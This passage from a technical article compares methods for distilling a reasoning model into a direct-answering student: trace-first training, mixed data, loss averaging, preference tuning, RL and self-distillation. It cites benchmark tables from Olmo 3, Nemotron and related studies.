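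| Benchmark | Direct answers only | Traces, then direct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 60.3 | 65.9 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 91.1 |
| HumanEvalPlus | 63.8 | 68.7 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 34.4 |
| IFEval | 81.0 | 84.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 27.0 | 27.1 |

The model that had trained on traces gained 5.6 points on MATH, 3.5 on GSM8K, 4.9 on HumanEvalPlus, 4.7 on GPQA and 3.7 on IFEval. Its AlpacaEval score hardly changed. Ettinger and colleagues report that its responses stayed about as long as before and contained no leftover traces, but they don't give token counts.

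Some of these gains could be luck. The GSM8K gain is about 2.9 standard errors, but the IFEval gain is only 1.6, and the HumanEvalPlus gain is less than one, amounting to eight more correct functions. The consistency is more persuasive, since scores didn't fall on any of the ten benchmarks compared.

Practice with complete traces could help a student in the second stage because it shows how a reasoning model gets from a hard question to its answer. The student may then need to guess less when it is given only the answer. Ettinger and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

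The second stage included some answer-only training. Its final dataset had about 2.15 million prompts, including about 99,000 science questions whose responses originally came with traces that the team removed. These questions made up less than 5% of the data, and the team doesn't report results without them, so the gains can't be attributed to the stripped answers.

#### Why did another team find no benefit?

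Boizard and colleagues, who had one teacher answer every prompt both with and without reasoning, also tried this order. They trained students on reasoning traces for 1.3 million general prompts and then on direct answers to 300,000 maths prompts. These students did no better than students trained on direct answers in both stages, and the smaller ones often did worse.

This seems to contradict the Olmo result, but the two experiments differ in several ways:

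| | Ettinger and colleagues | Boizard and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage of the comparison student | None | Direct answers to the same general prompts |
| Second stage | Broad mix of subjects | Maths only |
| Student | Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion parameters |

The different baselines alone could explain the conflict. Olmo's comparison model skipped the first stage, so the model trained on traces also had more training overall. In the other experiment, both students had a first stage with the same prompts. Both results can be right if an extra stage of direct answers would have helped Olmo as much as the traces did. Starting with traces would then be better than having no first stage, but no better than starting with direct answers.

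The second-stage data may matter too. Training only on maths can harm other skills, as it did in Huan and colleagues' experiments, whereas Olmo's second stage also covered chat, code and instruction following. But both of Boizard and colleagues' students had the same maths-only second stage. That stage could explain their result only if it erased more of what students had learned from traces than of what they had learned from direct answers. This is plausible, because switching from traces to direct answers is a bigger change than switching between sets of direct answers.

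The student models also differed in size and earlier training. Boizard and colleagues found the worst results in small models, and Olmo, with 7 billion parameters, is near the larger end of their range. Olmo's base model was also trained on some instruction data and reasoning traces late in pre-training, which may have prepared it to learn more from the trace stage.

Of these explanations, the baseline is the most convincing, because it doesn't require either team to have been unlucky or to have chosen unusual data. If it is right, a developer who wants only a non-reasoning model might do as well by spending the money for traces on more direct answers. Traces make training much more expensive. In two maths examples from Boizard and colleagues, the responses with traces are about eight and ten times as long as the direct ones. Ettinger and colleagues were building a reasoning model anyway,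 so their first stage cost nothing extra. Training on traces first is impossible when the teacher hides them.

### Mixing traces and direct answers

Boizard and colleagues also trained students on a mix of traces and direct answers. When 25% to 50% of the examples had traces, students did significantly better in maths than with direct answers alone, and their responses stayed concise, which is close to what a developer of a non-reasoning model wants. But the results were unstable. Accuracy varied a lot with the proportion of traces, especially on open-ended general questions, and once more than half of the examples had traces, the students abruptly started writing traces themselves.

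NVIDIA uses a much higher proportion of traces, but its models have a setting that turns reasoning off. To teach this setting, the company removed the traces from a random 10% of the 18 million examples for a smaller model (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). For Nemotron 3 Super, it removed them from only 3% of more than 7 million examples, or roughly 210,000. This is answer-only training on a small part of a reasoning model's data. Earlier, in *Llama-Nemotron*, the company instead used non-reasoning models to write the reasoning-off responses.

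Examples without reasoning traces can make up 3% of a dataset but a much smaller share of its tokens. Suppose every final answer has 400 tokens and every trace has 8,000. Out of 100 examples, the three without traces contain 1,200 tokens and the other 97 contain about 815,000. If every token counts equally, those three account for about 0.15% of the loss terms.

NVIDIA had a related problem with Nemotron 3 Super. After a single stage of SFT, the model did markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. The company solved this by changing how it averaged the loss in a second stage. For a batch of B responses, where response c has n_c tokens and a total loss of L_c, the two averages are

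$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_c L_c}{\sum_c n_c} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{response}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_c \frac{L_c}{n_c}$$

The first gives every token the same weight, so long responses dominate. The second gives every response the same weight, which in the example above would raise the direct answers' share of the weight from 0.15% to 3%. NVIDIA reports that the second stage restored performance on short outputs while keeping the model's reasoning ability. It doesn't say whether the change also improved reasoning-off mode, but judging by the arithmetic, it probably did.

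Removing traces from a few per cent of the data takes very little work, because it needs no new responses. It is unclear whether this produces a good direct-answering model. The main results in both Nemotron 3 reports don't include separate scores with reasoning off, and NVIDIA doesn't explain why it reduced the share from 10% to 3%. The approach also makes sense only for a developer who wants a reasoning model too.

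### Repairing the model afterwards

Most developers continue training after SFT, so a loss at that stage may not be permanent. For example, preference tuning restored LN-Nano's instruction following. Ettinger and colleagues report scores after each stage of training the final 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, averaged over three runs. PopQA tests factual recall, and all scores are percentages.

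| Benchmark | After SFT | After preference tuning | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| HumanEvalPlus | 69.8 | 72.9 | 77.2 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 37.9 | 40.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| PopQA | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |

(Another table in the same report gives the final IFEval score as 85.8%.)

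Preference tuning doubled the AlpacaEval score and barely changed IFEval. RL then raised IFEval by about four points. Some of that rise may be specific to the test, because the team's RL data for instruction following used the same types of instruction as IFEval. The three-point rise on IFBench, which the team kept out of development, is better evidence of a general improvement. RL also caused losses of its own, including a fall of 6.6 points on PopQA.

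#### Why preference tuning can help where imitation hurts

Ettinger and colleagues built many of their preference pairs by having the large model Qwen3 32B write the better response and the tiny Qwen3 0.6B write the worse one. The student learns from the difference between the two, which can work even when imitating the better response would no longer help.

They showed this on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo that had already finished SFT. Further SFT on the better responses lowered its average over ten benchmarks from 70.3% to 64.5%. Preference tuning with the same responses, paired with the weak model's, raised it to 72.9%. They argue that the model had already trained on better examples than Qwen3 32B's, so copying Qwen3 32B's responses made it worse, but it could still learn how to improve from the contrast between those responses and the weak model's.

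However, IFEval fell in both cases, from 79.7% to 76.0% with SFT and to 75.2% with preference tuning. It also fell during development of the non-reasoning model, when pairs from the large and tiny models raised AlpacaEval from 23.8% to 46.1% but lowered IFEval from 83.2% to 78.6%. Adding pairs chosen by a GPT judge brought IFEval back to 83.0% and raised AlpacaEval to 49.8%. Preference tuning improves whatever separates the better responses from the worse ones, so it doesn't reliably restore instruction following. For LN-Nano, NVIDIA had aimed one round specifically at instructions.

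#### The danger of repairing one skill

RL for a single skill can damage others. When Ettinger and colleagues trained an Olmo reasoning model with RL on instruction following alone, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. This isn't surprising, since IFEval's programs check only the form of a response. When they mixed in maths, code and general chat, the model did about as well on IFEval and kept its AlpacaEval score. They credit the judge model that scored the chat responses, which rewarded good writing. The experiment used a reasoning model, so the effect could differ in size in a model that answers directly.

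NVIDIA found the same pattern on a larger scale. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that RL on one kind of task often caused lasting drops in scores on other benchmarks, while training on all the tasks together gave steady gains. For Nemotron 3 Super, the company trained on 21 kinds of task at once for the same reason. Neither report gives figures for the single-task runs.

Generating responses takes most of the compute in RL. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model, the team used 20 machines to generate responses and eight to train on them. A non-reasoning model writes shorter responses, so training it should take less compute, but the developer still needs a reliable way to score every kind of response.

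### Letting the student write the training text

Much of the forgetting in the previous section came from training on text the student would rarely write. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the responses, while the teacher only evaluates them:

1. The student answers a prompt in its own words.
2. The teacher reads the student's response and, at every position, gives its own probabilities for the next token.
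3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each of those positions.
4. The updated student answers new prompts, and the process repeats.

Suppose the student is solving the muffin problem and has written "10t + 84 − 6t = 104, so". If it then writes "16t", a good teacher will give that token a low probability and "4t" a high one, so the student gets a correction at the point where its own solution went wrong. Ordinary SFT trains the student only on the teacher's solution, which might never reach the same point.

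R1 would be an awkward teacher in this process because it normally writes a trace before its answer, so its probabilities for an answer without a trace may not be very good. The method is also simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens, which R1 and the Qwen students don't. Commercial models are even harder to use as teachers, because the developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, and a service that returns only finished responses doesn't provide them.

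#### The student as its own teacher

Self-distillation gets round these problems by making the teacher a copy of the student. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, give the copy an advantage by adding a good response to its prompt. The student sees only the question x. The copy sees the question and an example response c, along with a request to answer in its own words. The student then answers the question, and training reduces the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the copy's:

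$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, c)\right)$$

The copy's parameters are a running average of the student's, so it improves as the student does. A copy that never changed gave worse results, and one that always matched the current student made training unstable. Computing the KL divergence at each token in the opposite direction also worked better, though the student still wrote the text.

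The method depends on the copy being able to use the example. On a set of tool-use tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% without an example and 100% with one. With an example, its responses also stayed fairly close to its usual behaviour: their KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a student trained on the examples with SFT.

Shenfeld and colleagues used each method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks. For comparison, they tried to repair the SFT students with a 2025 method, on-policy distillation from the original model on general prompts. All scores are percentages.

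| Task and training | New task | IFEval | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 74.3 | 65.8 |
| Chemistry, SFT | 66.2 | 35.3 | 54.8 |
| Chemistry, SFT then repair | 66.0 | 52.9 | 63.4 |
| Chemistry, self-distillation | 70.2 | 66.8 | 68.9 |
| Tool use, SFT | 63.2 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| Tool use, SFT then repair | 63.1 | 59.1 | 68.9 |
| Tool use, self-distillation | 70.6 | 71.9 | 68.3 |
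| Medicine, SFT | 35.5 | 56.6 | 62.1 |
| Medicine, SFT then repair | 35.6 | 67.6 | 63.1 |
| Medicine, self-distillation | 40.2 | 72.3 | 67.7 |

Self-distillation beat SFT on every new task and lost much less on IFEval. The gap in IFEval losses was largest after chemistry training, when SFT lowered the score by 39.0 points and self-distillation lowered it by 7.5. The repair kept almost everything the student had learned from SFT but recovered only some of its instruction following.

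Besides the better teacher, the student's own writing seems to matter. When the researchers trained a student on a fixed set of responses from the same copy, it did better on the tool-use task than with ordinary SFT, but not as well as with full self-distillation.

SFT could probably do better than these results suggest. Shenfeld and colleagues chose the training settings for each method that gave the best score on the new task, and Joshi and colleagues showed that this can cause avoidable forgetting. A fairer test would choose the SFT settings by both the new-task score and the amount of forgetting. But the choice of settings wouldn't by itself explain why self-distillation also scored higher on the new tasks.

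#### Would it work with R1's answers?

A developer could use R1's final answers as the examples, since the copy needs only a good response, not a trace. Shenfeld and colleagues instead used chemistry examples written by GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, and tool-use examples that came with the dataset. In their closest test, they trained Olmo 3 7B Think, a reasoning model, on medical examples without traces. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its average response from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7%, with responses averaging 4,180 tokens, so the student could learn from answers alone while keeping most of its own reasoning.

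For hard maths, the copy's prompt may give it too much information. If the prompt includes the answer 8,051 = 83 × 97, the copy may give a high probability to writing 83 immediately, even though a student without the example would have to search for it. Lee and colleagues found that traces written by a model that had been given the answer harmed the student. In self-distillation the student writes the text, which should reduce the danger, but the copy's probabilities still depend on what is in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues noticed a harmless version of this problem, in which some students began their responses with phrases like "Based on the text" although they had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly stopped this.

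Self-distillation also needs a capable student. On the chemistry task, it did worse than SFT with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, about four points better with the 7-billion one, and seven points better with the 14-billion one. Small models weren't good enough at using the example. The method also worked poorly for turning a non-reasoning model into one that writes out explicit reasoning, so it may be poor at teaching a student to show many more steps than the student usually does.

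Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long, because the student has to write a response for every training example. That is reasonable for a few thousand examples but would be a heavy computational load for the 1.3 million prompts in the direct experiment. A base model that can't yet answer questions properly would also make a poor teacher for itself. The method is therefore better suited to adding a skill to a finished assistant than to training one from a base model.

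### Asking the teacher to show its key steps

None of these remedies adds the steps missing from R1's answers. To add them, Wang and colleagues propose asking the reasoning model to include the essential steps in its final answer. The proposal is untested, but it would be easy to try because it changes only the prompt, and it would work with commercial models that hide their traces.

The student would have to be able to follow the steps. For the factors of 8,051, a useful answer would show the search: dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, dividing by 11 leaves 10, dividing by 13 leaves 4, and so on until 83, which leaves no remainder. R1's answer may not include the steps that a student needs when it can't see the trace. The stepwise method described earlier is a more thorough way to get those steps, but it takes several requests for each problem.

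Longer answers also make the student more expensive to run, and with enough steps it would start to resemble the reasoning model the developer was trying to avoid. The extra steps would cause the same problems as summaries when a request limits the length or format of the response. A developer should therefore ask for extra steps only on maths, science and coding prompts, and leave R1's answers to other requests as they are.
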